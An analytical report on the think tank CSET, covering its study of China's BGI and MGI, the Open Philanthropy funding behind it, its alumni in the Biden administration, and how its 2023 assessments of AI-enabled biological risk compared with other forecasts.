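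Puglisi and Rask report that state-linked and BGI-linked shareholders together hold 57% of BGI's listed company through its publicly traded shares, and 69% of MGI. These totals don't measure state ownership alone. MGI's chairman, Wang Jian, a co-founder of BGI, owns 52% of MGI through two other companies, according to the same study, so state-linked investors can't hold a majority of MGI. Another figure, that 75% of MGI's private shareholders have government ties, is based on the number of shareholders, not the size of their stakes.

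So the study doesn't show that the Chinese state owns most of MGI. It makes a better case that the state supports and can influence both companies, since a government can pressure a company through loans, purchasing rules and the law without owning most of its shares.

Puglisi and Rask doubt that tariffs and export controls would do much, because in a new field there are often no goods to tax yet. They would rather protect Americans' genetic data, change competition law to account for state-backed rivals, and help American companies turn research into products.

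#### BGI's response and the legal threats

BGI rejected the study, telling National Review that it had distorted public financial information and that founders and executives privately own the group (*Ex-Georgetown Researcher Claims School Has Withheld Support amid Chinese Biotech Firm’s Threats*, 2024). BGI compared Chinese state investment to American public pension funds buying shares. That comparison applies to passive shareholdings, but not to the study's points about purchasing rules or the gene bank.

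The dispute is part of a longer one with the US government. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese company BGI Group rejects rights accusation after US sanctions* reports that the Commerce Department had restricted three BGI units' access to American technology, saying BGI's products might contribute to surveillance. BGI responded that its services were only for civilian and scientific purposes. The Pentagon lists the group as a Chinese military company, and in June 2026 BGI Group (2026) again denied that the Chinese government or military controls it.

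Puglisi (2024) said in *Testimony before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* that BGI's lawyers had written to her on 17 June 2024, accusing her of defamation and asking for a retraction. MGI's lawyers wrote in July and asked for changes. Neither company had sued by the time of the hearing that September.

Puglisi also criticised her former employer, testifying that Georgetown University had refused to indemnify her and that colleagues at CSET had fiercely opposed the paper during internal review, even though it had passed five peer reviews and a fact-check. One comment called some of her points a "dog-whistle". She added that CSET's director had given a Chinese official her email address in 2023, and that a Chinese diplomat then wrote to criticise her earlier testimony.

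Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, replied that CSET and Georgetown stood "fully behind the report" and would defend its authors in court. According to National Review, he said Georgetown had offered Puglisi its own lawyers and she had chosen to hire her own. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a university can offer its own lawyers and still refuse to pay for outside ones. A researcher in a dispute with her employer also has good reason to want an independent lawyer.

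BGI quickly cited the internal criticism to support its own position. But harsh review comments don't make a finding wrong, and Murdick defended tough reviews as essential for this kind of work. CSET published the paper and stood by it under legal threat, which matters more for judging CSET's independence than the tone of the comments.

### Genetic data and biobanks

Puglisi complained to Congress that researchers in China can use the public genetic databases that scientists elsewhere have built, while Chinese law limits what they share in return. Western governments have since made their biomedical databases harder for China to use.

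CSET's *Biotech* connects China's efforts to create huge domestic biobanks with the growing limits on access to Western databases. A biobank stores biological samples, usually with health records, so that researchers can look for links between genes and disease. Venkatram commented on China's efforts for a Bloomberg article in 2026, according to CSET.

This is a problem for the policy that Puglisi and Rask recommend. Protecting American patients' data is reasonable on privacy grounds alone, but it may not slow China for long, because a country with 1.4 billion people can collect plenty of data itself. Both sides also lose when researchers can't compare populations. Puglisi and Rask seem aware of the danger, since they warn against protecting data so heavily that innovation suffers, and they want secure platforms where American researchers can share data.

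### Prizes, open data and the other half of CSET's work

The Genesis Mission, the federal programme to speed up science with AI, is intended to open large government datasets and bring in private companies. According to CSET, Batalis and Ali Crawford argue in a February 2026 blog post that prize competitions can be an effective way to carry out such a programme, and they use recent scientific competitions to suggest how to design the incentives. Congress's 2026 defence act and a national commission on biotechnology also recognise prizes as a tool.

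Unlike grants, which pay a team to try something, prizes pay only for results. They can attract people who would never apply for a grant, and the government doesn't need to guess in advance who will succeed. Prizes suit problems with a clear test of success, and they favour teams that can afford to work unpaid until they win, so they are a poor replacement for the NIH's funding of basic research.

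CSET's two lines of work conflict here, as they did in its advice to NIST on biological data. The shared data that the Genesis Mission needs could also improve models that someone could misuse. A prize for predicting how well a drug blocks a virus could also reward progress in predicting what makes a virus more harmful. The apprenticeships carry a small risk of the same kind because they spread practical skill in growing living cells, and Batalis's 2023 explainer described a lack of hands-on skill as one of the things that stop beginners.

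The conflict is sharpest for data on how viruses infect people and spread, because scientists developing vaccines need the same details that an attacker would want. It is much weaker for factory training and human genetic data. Technicians in a drug factory learn to follow set procedures on supervised equipment, and a country that avoided training them would give up vaccines to remove a tiny risk. The concerns about human genetic data are mostly privacy and competition.

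The government has more control here than over a model that a university has already put online, because it owns many of the datasets and writes the rules of any prize it pays for. It could open most of the data to everyone, restrict the small part that concerns dangerous pathogens through the tiered access that Guerra favours, and require a safety review before a winning team publishes its model. This would slow a few competitions and annoy some entrants, but adding these conditions before a competition opens is far easier than withdrawing a dangerous model afterwards.

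## CSET's funders and the staff who joined the Biden administration

CSET gives most of its advice to the federal government, and some of its staff joined the Biden administration in 2021. Nearly all of CSET's money at the time came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on catastrophic risks from AI and pandemics. Critics argue that the foundation gained too much influence over federal AI policy through the people and organisations it funded.

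### The founding grant

Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch CSET, according to the foundation's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* confirms the figure. Muehlhauser (2019) publicly announced the grant for the foundation on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*.

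CSET was meant to give policymakers nonpartisan technical analysis, starting with AI and security. The grant page lists three goals: following important technologies around the world, writing reports with practical policy options, and preparing staff and students for "key roles within the policy community". So the funder hoped from the beginning that people from CSET would go into government.

The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. He also has a master's degree in public health, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), and CNAS's *Dr. Jason Matheny* adds that he worked at the Center for Biosecurity and co-founded two biotechnology companies. But he told Georgetown that CSET would make sure it was keeping up with policymakers' needs on AI before expanding to other topics.

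Open Philanthropy had doubts about the grant because it worried that CSET, by drawing attention to AI, could encourage heavy government regulation, which it thought might be premature and harmful. This concern fits poorly with the later accusation that the foundation funded think tanks to get AI regulated, though its views may have changed as AI improved.

The foundation also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021. Five months later, with Dewey Murdick in charge of CSET, the foundation gave the center its second-largest grant.

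### Later grants and other funders

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, another early supporter, granted $2 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, according to its grant record, *Georgetown University*. The table lists the grants whose exact amounts the funders have published.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million over five years | Launching CSET |
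| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2 million over two years | AI and cybersecurity |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8 million | General support, mainly for security and AI |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38.92 million over three years | General support, mainly for security and AI |
| October 2024 | Hewlett Foundation | $275,000 over one year | General support, with biotechnology among the topics |

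Open Philanthropy's three grants total $101.92 million. CSET put the 2021 increase at $42 million and its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. The Washington Examiner puts Open Philanthropy's share at $97 million, which equals the founding grant plus $42 million and so probably omits some funding. By any of these figures, CSET depended almost completely on Open Philanthropy.

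Open Philanthropy filed all three grants under risks from advanced AI rather than biosecurity, but some of the money went to biology. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, reports that the 2021 grant would pay for new reports on biotechnology, among other subjects. CSET published its map of high-containment laboratories a year later. A grant for AI safety therefore likely paid for much of CSET's early research on pathogens and vaccines.

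CSET (2023) named Open Philanthropy in its annual report as the only donor above $100 million, and said it planned to diversify its funding. The Hewlett Foundation, the Musk Foundation and the NobleReach Foundation had each given between $1 million and $6 million. A year later, CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) listed Open Philanthropy under "$10,000,000+". This doesn't mean its support had shrunk, because CSET had changed the top band and the list appears to be cumulative.

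The newer donors include companies that build AI or sell the chips for it. By September 2026, the list in CSET's *Funding Policy* included Google's charitable arm, Google Research, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and Scale AI, as well as a safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Most of these gifts are small, but Google's charitable arm has given at least $1 million. Google makes some of the chatbots and biological tools that CSET assesses.

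#### Whether the main funder is still paying

CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the centre's 2025 donors. Open Philanthropy isn't on the list under either name. Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm were the two largest donors, giving at least $1 million each. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and three foundations each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

The foundation may still be supporting CSET, since a think tank can spend an old grant for years. But The Hoya reported in 2021 that the money would last through 2025, and CSET has announced no new grant of that size. Open Philanthropy's support averaged about $15 million a year over those seven years. The bands for the 2025 donors add up to at least $2.4 million, with no upper limit for the two largest, so it is unclear how much of the old funding CSET has replaced.

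CSET had 63 full-time staff in 2023, and Toner has since put the number at about 50. Funding may not explain the drop, but a smaller, more varied set of donors would change the debate about CSET's independence, because CSET would depend less on a foundation worried about AI and more on companies that sell it.

### Why the funder's views matter

Open Philanthropy expected AI to be good for society overall, but it saw serious risks from deliberate misuse and from unintended consequences. It was especially concerned about accidents and about dangers from competition among several countries, such as an arms race. It also thought national security officials cared too much about having better technology than their rivals, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It cited *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, for this argument. The foundation had paid for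 outreach about the report, and Danzig later became a small donor to CSET.

The foundation's website lists biosecurity and pandemic preparedness alongside advanced AI under global catastrophic risks. A paper arguing that AI makes a pandemic more likely would support both programmes. Readers therefore have reason to check CSET's biology reports for exaggeration, which requires comparing them with the evidence.

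By October 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. If that total includes the grants to CSET, CSET received nearly a third of it. Other recipients included the Center for AI Safety, which had just registered its first federal lobbyist, and Rethink Priorities, which received $2.7 million to study how governments should handle AI. The foundation also gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks, according to a 2024 letter from the Senate Commerce Committee.

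CSET's choice of topics is some evidence that the funder did not direct its work. Much of the biology team's output is about vaccine factories, apprenticeships and competition with China. A foundation that thought Washington was too focused on technological superiority is unlikely to have ordered a study of how to stay ahead of a Chinese DNA-sequencing company.

### Who went into government

By August 2021, former CSET staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office, Congress and other parts of the government, according to the center. Some current staff were also on fellowships in Congress and the executive branch. Critics have since focused on Matheny and Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity.

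According to a news report on CSET's website, Matheny was simultaneously a deputy assistant to the president, the White House science office's deputy director for national security, and the National Security Council's coordinator for technology. He left in June 2022 and became chief executive of RAND the next month, according to his official witness biography, *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). RAND has since published important studies of AI and biological risk, including the early trial of attack planning. Matheny was also one of five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic, which the company announced in September 2023.

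Buchanan joined the administration while Matheny was in the White House. According to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom of information law, Matheny hired him to help write its AI policies. Buchanan became known mainly for his part in restricting sales of advanced computer chips to China.

Anna Puglisi, who advised the White House on biosecurity after leaving CSET, had the most direct connection to biology, but her programme at CSET did not cover the misuse of AI.

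Matheny may also have worked on biology at the White House, because his titles covered technology and national security in general. But the public arguments about his and Buchanan's time there concern AI and chips. Both men had left CSET before it published its laboratory map in August 2022, and well over a year before Batalis's explainer on AI and biological risk. Batalis and Venkatram, who wrote most of CSET's later work on the subject, still work there.

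### The criticism and the replies

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows. Another senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now.

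Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government. CSET hosted some of them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet that also summarised Politico's reporting. Hosting a fellow is different from sending a former employee to the White House, but people arguing about Open Philanthropy's network often conflate the two.

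The foundation's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that Open Philanthropy had no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. But the foundation had helped to create the programme and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 fellows, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Levine's point about who chose the fellows also does little to answer an objection from Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Stretton objects to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

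Horizon argues that it solves a real problem. It told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that technical experts and government managers come from very different worlds, and that many people with shared interests never find each other. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain why a donor with views on the policies should provide the money.

The foundation published the amounts of its CSET grants, its reasons for making them, its doubts, and its aim of preparing people for policy jobs. Lazzaro says the foundation exerts its influence covertly, which is unfair in the case of these grants.

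#### Who paid the borrowed staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows federal agencies to borrow staff from universities and non-profits, which usually keep paying their salaries. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, began investigating such arrangements in July 2024 and asked four agencies for records of anyone they had borrowed to carry out President Biden's AI order. Cruz inferred that the agencies must have used outside staff to complete so many tasks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

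His better point was about secrecy. Agencies don't have to report these staff loans to the government's personnel office, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024). A public register of borrowed staff and their employers would cost very little and would let honest officials show who had paid them.

Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the government reimbursed it every month, so the money did not ultimately come from CSET's donors. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

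#### The connection to Anthropic

The Washington Examiner also points out that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip export restrictions that Buchanan had helped design. On this view, people with links to an investor in Anthropic entered government and made policies that Anthropic wanted.

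The order of events weakens this argument. Open Philanthropy funded CSET two years before Moskovitz made the investment, so the founding grant can't have been meant to protect it. CSET was also writing about AI chips a year before the pandemic shortages made them front-page news. The Washington Examiner itself accepts that ties to CSET don't mean the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often choose people who already agree with them.

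In 2025, Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Some of the criticism is inaccurate. In a September 2024 letter, Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money comes mainly from one couple.

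#### How independent CSET was

In its defence, CSET says its donors don't choose its research. According to its Funding Policy, topics come from policymakers' questions and from its own staff. Employees must tell their managers about outside interests that overlap with their work, and CSET reviews these disclosures twice a year. CSET keeps the register of disclosures internal, so outsiders can't check it. Murdick argued in 2021 that large, long-term grants make researchers more independent, because they don't have to satisfy a funder with a series of short projects.

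Murdick had a point, since general support leaves a think tank much freer than a contract for a particular report does. But a donor that provides almost all of a think tank's money can influence its work without giving instructions, because the staff know that the donor will decide on the next grant.

A donor can also have influence by choosing whom to fund. Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Toner, another member of the founding team and now CSET's director, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Choosing grantees this way is normal for a foundation and not improper. But it makes CSET's freedom to choose its own topics weaker evidence of independence, because the funder already had a good idea of what these people thought was important.

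CSET also says in the policy that it does not advocate for policies, although its publications may include researchers' views on what would improve security. That distinction may be unclear to readers of the 2024 paper on DNA orders, which called on the government to make screening compulsory.

### Did CSET's alumni shape biology policy?

A critic who claims that CSET shaped a policy through its former staff has to show that the staff moved into government, that the policy resembled CSET's advice, and that the advice caused the policy. People often treat the staff moves alone as proof.

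Working at CSET only partly explains why its staff moved into government. Matheny had already run an intelligence research agency and, in 2016, helped lead the work on a White House plan for AI research. Others on the founding team had worked for the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. An administration looking for experts on technology and security might well have hired some of the same people even if CSET had never existed.

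On chips, policy also resembled CSET's advice, and there is some sign that the advice influenced it. CSET claims that its research helped lay the groundwork for the 2022 law subsidising American chip factories and informed several administrations' thinking about exports to China. It also points out that Biden's order on American investment in Chinese technology adopted some of the same policies as a CSET report. Think tanks have good reason to exaggerate their influence, but these claims at least name specific policies that readers can compare with the reports.

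The case for biology is much weaker. The Biden administration's most important biology measure that CSET also supported was a plan to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which was part of Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. CSET published its commentary on the plan and its call for compulsory screening after Biden had signed the order, and its earlier biology reports were about laboratories, pathogen research and vaccines, so its published advice on screening can't have been the source of the plan. Federal advisers had also recommended a focus on DNA orders long before CSET existed.

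CSET might have given the same advice in private, since its staff held more than 300 briefings in 2023. In its annual report for that year, CSET took credit for work on chips and investment but claimed no such success in biology. It said only that its researchers had challenged common beliefs about AI and biological risk and suggested improvements to existing policies.

CSET later made stronger claims about its biology team's influence. The 2024 Annual Report describes the team's work as directly influencing national security decisions. The evidence it gives includes citations by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, and briefings to two congressional committees and a State Department advisory board that followed the team's report on China and medical AI. The 2025 Annual Report adds that the team's findings directly informed executive branch policy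 and the commission's final recommendations, but it doesn't specify which policy or which recommendations. A citation shows that somebody read the work and found it useful, but not that it changed a decision.

By 2025, Biden's appointees had also left, but Trump's May 2025 order came closer to CSET's position on DNA screening than Biden's had. Owen Daniels, a CSET associate director, told the BBC that parts of Trump's AI plan looked promising in light of CSET's earlier recommendations. Government policy can evidently come to resemble CSET's advice without help from its alumni in the Biden White House, either because the advice reaches officials in other ways, such as briefings, or because many people reach the same conclusions.

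The evidence of outside influence on the 2023 order is stronger for RAND than for CSET. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4. Section 4 covers AI safety and includes the provisions on synthetic DNA. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny, by then head of RAND, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed an important executive action due the following week.

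Cruz's letter adds that the order contains all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress that September. The overlap doesn't prove that RAND influenced the order, because the testimony came only six weeks before Biden signed it, and the official may have been recommending ideas the White House was already drafting.

So if Open Philanthropy's money influenced the order's biology provisions, it more likely did so through RAND, where CSET's founder had gone, than through anything CSET wrote. Even that is uncertain, because Section 4 is long and mostly unrelated to biology, and Cruz's letter doesn't identify which passages RAND drafted. Early drafts of the order would help answer this. Freedom of information requests have already produced the papers on Buchanan's hiring and might produce those drafts too.

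## How measured the threat assessments were

In *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, given to a Senate subcommittee on threats from new technology in September 2023, CSET's director wrote that news coverage of chatbots helping non-experts to cause a pandemic "may exaggerate the threat" (Murdick, 2023). He called chatbots a "convenient tool" and not yet a "game-changing enabler", since anyone could already find scientific protocols and laboratory tutorials online. Critics had reason to expect alarm from CSET instead, because Open Philanthropy worried about both AI and pandemics.

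The previous witness, Jeff Alstott of RAND, disagreed, testifying that existing AI was "already capable of assisting non-state actors with biological attacks" (hearing transcript, U.S. Senate, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). But when Senator Maggie Hassan asked him about the danger, Alstott said RAND was still working out how large it was. RAND had not yet finished its experiment comparing teams with and without AI. When it did, the two groups' plans did not differ significantly.

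Neither man had the evidence to settle the question. "Assisting" is a weak claim, because a search engine assists too. Murdick's examples showed that the information existed, but not that beginners could use it. He limited his judgement to chatbots "at this stage" and warned that a low priority could rise to the top "next month or in two years". This caution was wise, because he also judged in the same testimony that language models were unlikely to be a priority for China, whose companies now make the best open-weight models.

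Murdick also asked Congress to require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA. So CSET had publicly called for a mandate six weeks before Biden's executive order and nine months before the *Applied Biosafety* paper. CSET could therefore have influenced the order's screening plan, but it is still not the most likely source. Alstott also asked for screening, in what is probably the list of six recommendations that Senator Cruz later compared with the order.

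### The form of the 2023 explainer

Three months later, Batalis was more careful than her director had been. She limited her analysis to the tools of autumn 2023, gave separate answers for each kind of user and tool, and wrote that it was "unclear whether or by how much" chatbots were more useful than an internet search. One of the two reviewers she named, Matthew Walsh of Johns Hopkins University, was outside CSET but was also writing the paper on DNA orders with her, so his review was not fully independent.

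Batalis's boldest claim, and the explainer's first takeaway, is that biological harm is already possible without AI, "even for non-experts". As evidence that many people learn the basics, she cites the 237,338 American students who took the Advanced Placement biology exam in 2022 and the more than 75,000 people who have entered an international genetic engineering competition. But she gives no example of a novice who caused harm, and she accepts that a lack of laboratory experience could stop one.

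The explainer doesn't include even rough probabilities. A reader can't tell whether "unclear" meant a 5% or a 50% chance that chatbots made a big difference, and those would justify very different policies. Any exact figure would have been guesswork in 2023, but a range would have shown officials how worried Batalis was, and she could have revised it as evidence came in.

She came closest to saying what would change her mind about design tools. She listed what a chatbot would have to do before a beginner could use these tools, and readers can compare that list with the AI agents of 2026. She set no such test for chatbots on their own, although an obvious one would have been whether beginners with a chatbot clearly outperformed beginners with only the internet in a trial. The National Academies later recommended stating conditions in advance. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025),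 a post from the University of Virginia, contrasts this approach with blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a checklist for such assessments. By that standard, Batalis does well on the obstacle that AI removes (finding and understanding sources) and on the physical constraints that remain. She does less well on the size of the change, and she does not define the threshold of harm.

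### What others were claiming

CSET was not the first to distinguish the two kinds of AI. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, introduced the term "biological design tool", and Batalis cites him for it. Sandbrink argued that language models could give more people access to existing capabilities, that design tools could increase the maximum harm anyone could do, and that the two together might do both.

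He called these risks "still largely speculative" but speculated much further than CSET did. He thought design tools might eventually lead to pathogens worse than any in nature, including some that threatened human existence. He also considered whether AI could make biological weapons more attractive to governments, a possibility Batalis left out. He treated hands-on skill more carefully too, separating physical technique, which a chatbot can barely teach, from undocumented tips that someone could put into words.

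The most influential forecast came from Anthropic's chief executive. In July 2023, he told senators that the models of the time could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*), which is fairly close to CSET's view. He also predicted a "substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years unless companies and governments added safeguards.

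Amodei based this on the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms. Multiplied together, the rates he gave come to between 6-fold and 20-fold growth a year. The next step in his argument is the weakest, because nobody knew how much biological skill a given amount of computing would produce. He described six months of tests with biosecurity experts only in outline, so outsiders couldn't check them.

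His deadline has passed. He was right that models would improve very quickly, and Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to give significant help with known weapons. He was too pessimistic if he meant that they would supply every step reliably, since written plans still contained errors in 2026 that would have made them fail. But he predicted only a risk, and only if safeguards were missing, so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong, and CSET's explainer has the same fault.

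Batalis mentioned the forecast in an endnote, quoting a headline about chatbots designing bioweapons "within years" as an example of claims then in the news. She didn't assess whether the forecast was plausible, which was the question Congress most needed help with.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined which biological tools might become dangerous. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose describe sorting the tools by capability, maturity and ease of misuse. They also trace how AI affects each step from intention to release. They warn that people could overstate the threat or fail to recognise it. Batalis refers readers to their report for details of individual tools.

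A month before Batalis, Janet Egan and Eric Rosenbach had reached almost the same conclusion in the Belfer Center's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*. They thought it "not clear" that chatbots offered significant advantages over the internet, and said concern was moving towards future models.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical than any of these. They concluded that current language models and biological tools "do not pose an immediate risk". They cited Batalis among those who had described how chatbots might help, and quoted a federal biotechnology commission, which decided in January 2024 that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon.

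Peppin and colleagues fairly criticized the early experiments as small and often poorly documented, but this criticism applies equally to the findings of no significant effect. They also say that every comparison with the internet found a non-significant increase, but their table includes one for which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without saying whether it was significant. Several members of the team worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models.

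| | AI at the time | What might come next |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbrink, June 2023 | Risks "still largely speculative" | Worse pathogens, within reach of more people |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Fills in some steps, "incompletely and unreliably" | "Substantial risk" of filling in all of them in two to three years |
| Alstott, September 2023 | "Already capable of assisting" attacks | A lone actor could kill millions |
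| Murdick, September 2023 | A "convenient tool" | Priorities could change quickly |
| Belfer Center, November 2023 | "Not clear" that it beats the internet | More capable models may be more worrying |
| Batalis, December 2023 | "Unclear whether or by how much" it beats the internet | Not assessed |
| Peppin and colleagues, 2024 | No "immediate risk" | Needs better research |

Most of these people held similar views of the AI of 2023. Their large disagreements were about the future, which Batalis deliberately excluded. This made her explainer easier to defend but less useful, because policy is slow. The DNA screening that Biden ordered in October 2023 reached its present form only in November 2026, long after the chatbots she had assessed were obsolete.

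#### Whether the tone followed the money

Open Philanthropy funded Sandbrink's doctoral research and also gave money to RAND and CSET, but these grantees did not present a single message on AI and biology. Sandbrink warned of an existential threat, and witnesses from RAND and CSET contradicted each other before the same senators. Amodei cited Jason Matheny, CSET's founder and by then head of RAND, as sharing some of his concerns.

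On chatbots and biology, CSET's tone doesn't appear to have followed its main funder's concerns in either direction. Its calm does fit another of the foundation's worries, that attention to AI might bring regulation too early. But in the same testimony Murdick asked for reports of AI harms, outside audits and perhaps a new federal agency, which is hard to reconcile with an effort to delay regulation.

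### "Already possible without AI"

CSET's central argument is that people can already cause biological harm without AI. If true, this shows that AI isn't necessary for such harm, but it doesn't rule out that AI could enable many more people to cause it.

How much AI adds to the risk depends on how many people try and how likely each attempt is to succeed. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of successes. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

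| Case | Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| More people try | 300 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| More people try and each does better | 300 | 0.2% | 0.6 |
| 200 unskilled newcomers join the original 100 | 300 | 0.1% for the first 100, 0.01% for the newcomers | 0.12 |

Harm is possible without AI in the first case, as CSET says, but the third case is six times as bad. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10% in the first case to about 45% in the third. Almost everyone fails in both cases, so an investigator who looked at individual attempts might conclude that AI had changed very little.

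The last row shows that more attempts barely change the expected number of successes if chatbots mostly attract people with no realistic chance. Uplift trials give some idea of whether people do better with AI, but there are no good data on how many more people would try.

Batalis did warn that belief in chatbots could attract new attackers. Sandbrink had made the same point earlier, adding that more attempts make it more likely that one will succeed. But Batalis's warning is in the body of her summary, while "already possible without AI" is her first key takeaway, which a busy official is more likely to remember.

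#### When the argument does work

With one more premise, the argument does support a conclusion about uplift. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, divides an attack into six steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, each with its own chance of success. He thinks it reasonable to assume that chatbots raise the chance of success at the planning step. But he also rates planning as easy already, and making and testing an agent as hard. (He stresses that these ratings are only his own judgement.)

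Chatbots add little to an attacker's chance of success if they help only with a step that was already easy. For example, if an attacker has a 90% chance of completing the planning and a 5% chance of making the agent, raising the first figure to 100% increases the overall chance of success by only about a ninth, while raising the second to 10% doubles it.

Murdick told the senators that the information barrier was "already extremely low". Later evidence counts against that claim, since beginners with the whole internet did far worse on practical virology questions than beginners with chatbots. Many other obstacles remained, but CSET was wrong to treat this one as nearly gone.

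#### The case for looking beyond AI

There is a good case for CSET's emphasis even if AI adds more than a little to the threat. Officials have limited time, and Batalis warned that concentrating on AI could draw attention away from older gaps in biosecurity. A government that focused only on chatbots would also miss other changes in the threat. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, pointed out that gene editing, DNA sequencing and DNA synthesis were changing it independently of AI.

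CSET's preferred safeguards also work whatever the source of the threat, so people who disagreed about the danger could agree on a policy. Sandbrink and Alstott were much more worried than Murdick, but all three wanted mandatory DNA screening.

The size of AI's effect still matters. If safeguards stop 90% of would-be successes, the expected number falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the table's first case and from 0.6 to 0.06 in its third. The third is still six times the first, and safeguards would have to stop more than 98% to bring it down to 0.01. Some safeguards may also work less well against AI-assisted attackers, as Batalis and her co-authors predicted for screening and design tools.

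Estimates of uplift matter even more for measures aimed at AI itself. Amodei wanted models to pass safety tests before release. Alstott wanted the government to be able to hold back an unsafe model and to require reports on large computing clusters. These measures cost money and slow down useful products, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much AI adds to the danger. CSET's argument about what is possible without AI doesn't show how much that is.

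### How the wording changed

By December 2024, CSET had moved from chatbots to biological threats in general. Batalis acknowledged that the news and policy debate focused on AI, but repeated that pathogens and toxins "can already cause harm without this emerging technology". She wanted policymakers to have tools against biological threats "regardless of source". This was a sensible basis for a map of safeguards, but it did not take the question of uplift further than she had a year earlier.

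The language has become more urgent since then. In December 2025, CSET described the essay by Batalis and Venkatram as explaining how AI and biotechnology "are reshaping biosecurity". Its August 2026 notice about AI-designed viruses mentions concerns about misuse. Both notices also stress the technology's benefits, but neither repeats the earlier phrase "may exaggerate the threat".

The change isn't completely consistent. An undated notice from CSET about an Axios article on disease surveillance says that concerns over AI-generated threats "have waned". It is unclear whether this was the view of Batalis, Axios or whoever wrote the notice. All three notices are a few sentences long and summarise articles in other publications, so they are weak evidence of what the biology team thinks.

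CSET hasn't said whether its assessment has changed or, if so, why, though it would be reasonable to become more worried as the models improve. Its longer biology publications since 2023 don't revisit whether chatbots are more helpful than an internet search, although the evidence on that question is now far better. A later report from the Belfer Center calls the lowering of barriers "the most immediate misuse risk", which contrasts directly with CSET's doubts in 2023.

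### CSET's own method for judging misuse

CSET already has a method for this kind of reassessment, from outside its biology team. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) explains how to judge whether people are likely to misuse a particular AI system for a particular purpose. Josh Goldstein worked at CSET and Girish Sastry at OpenAI. CSET published a shorter version of the paper for policymakers in 2025.

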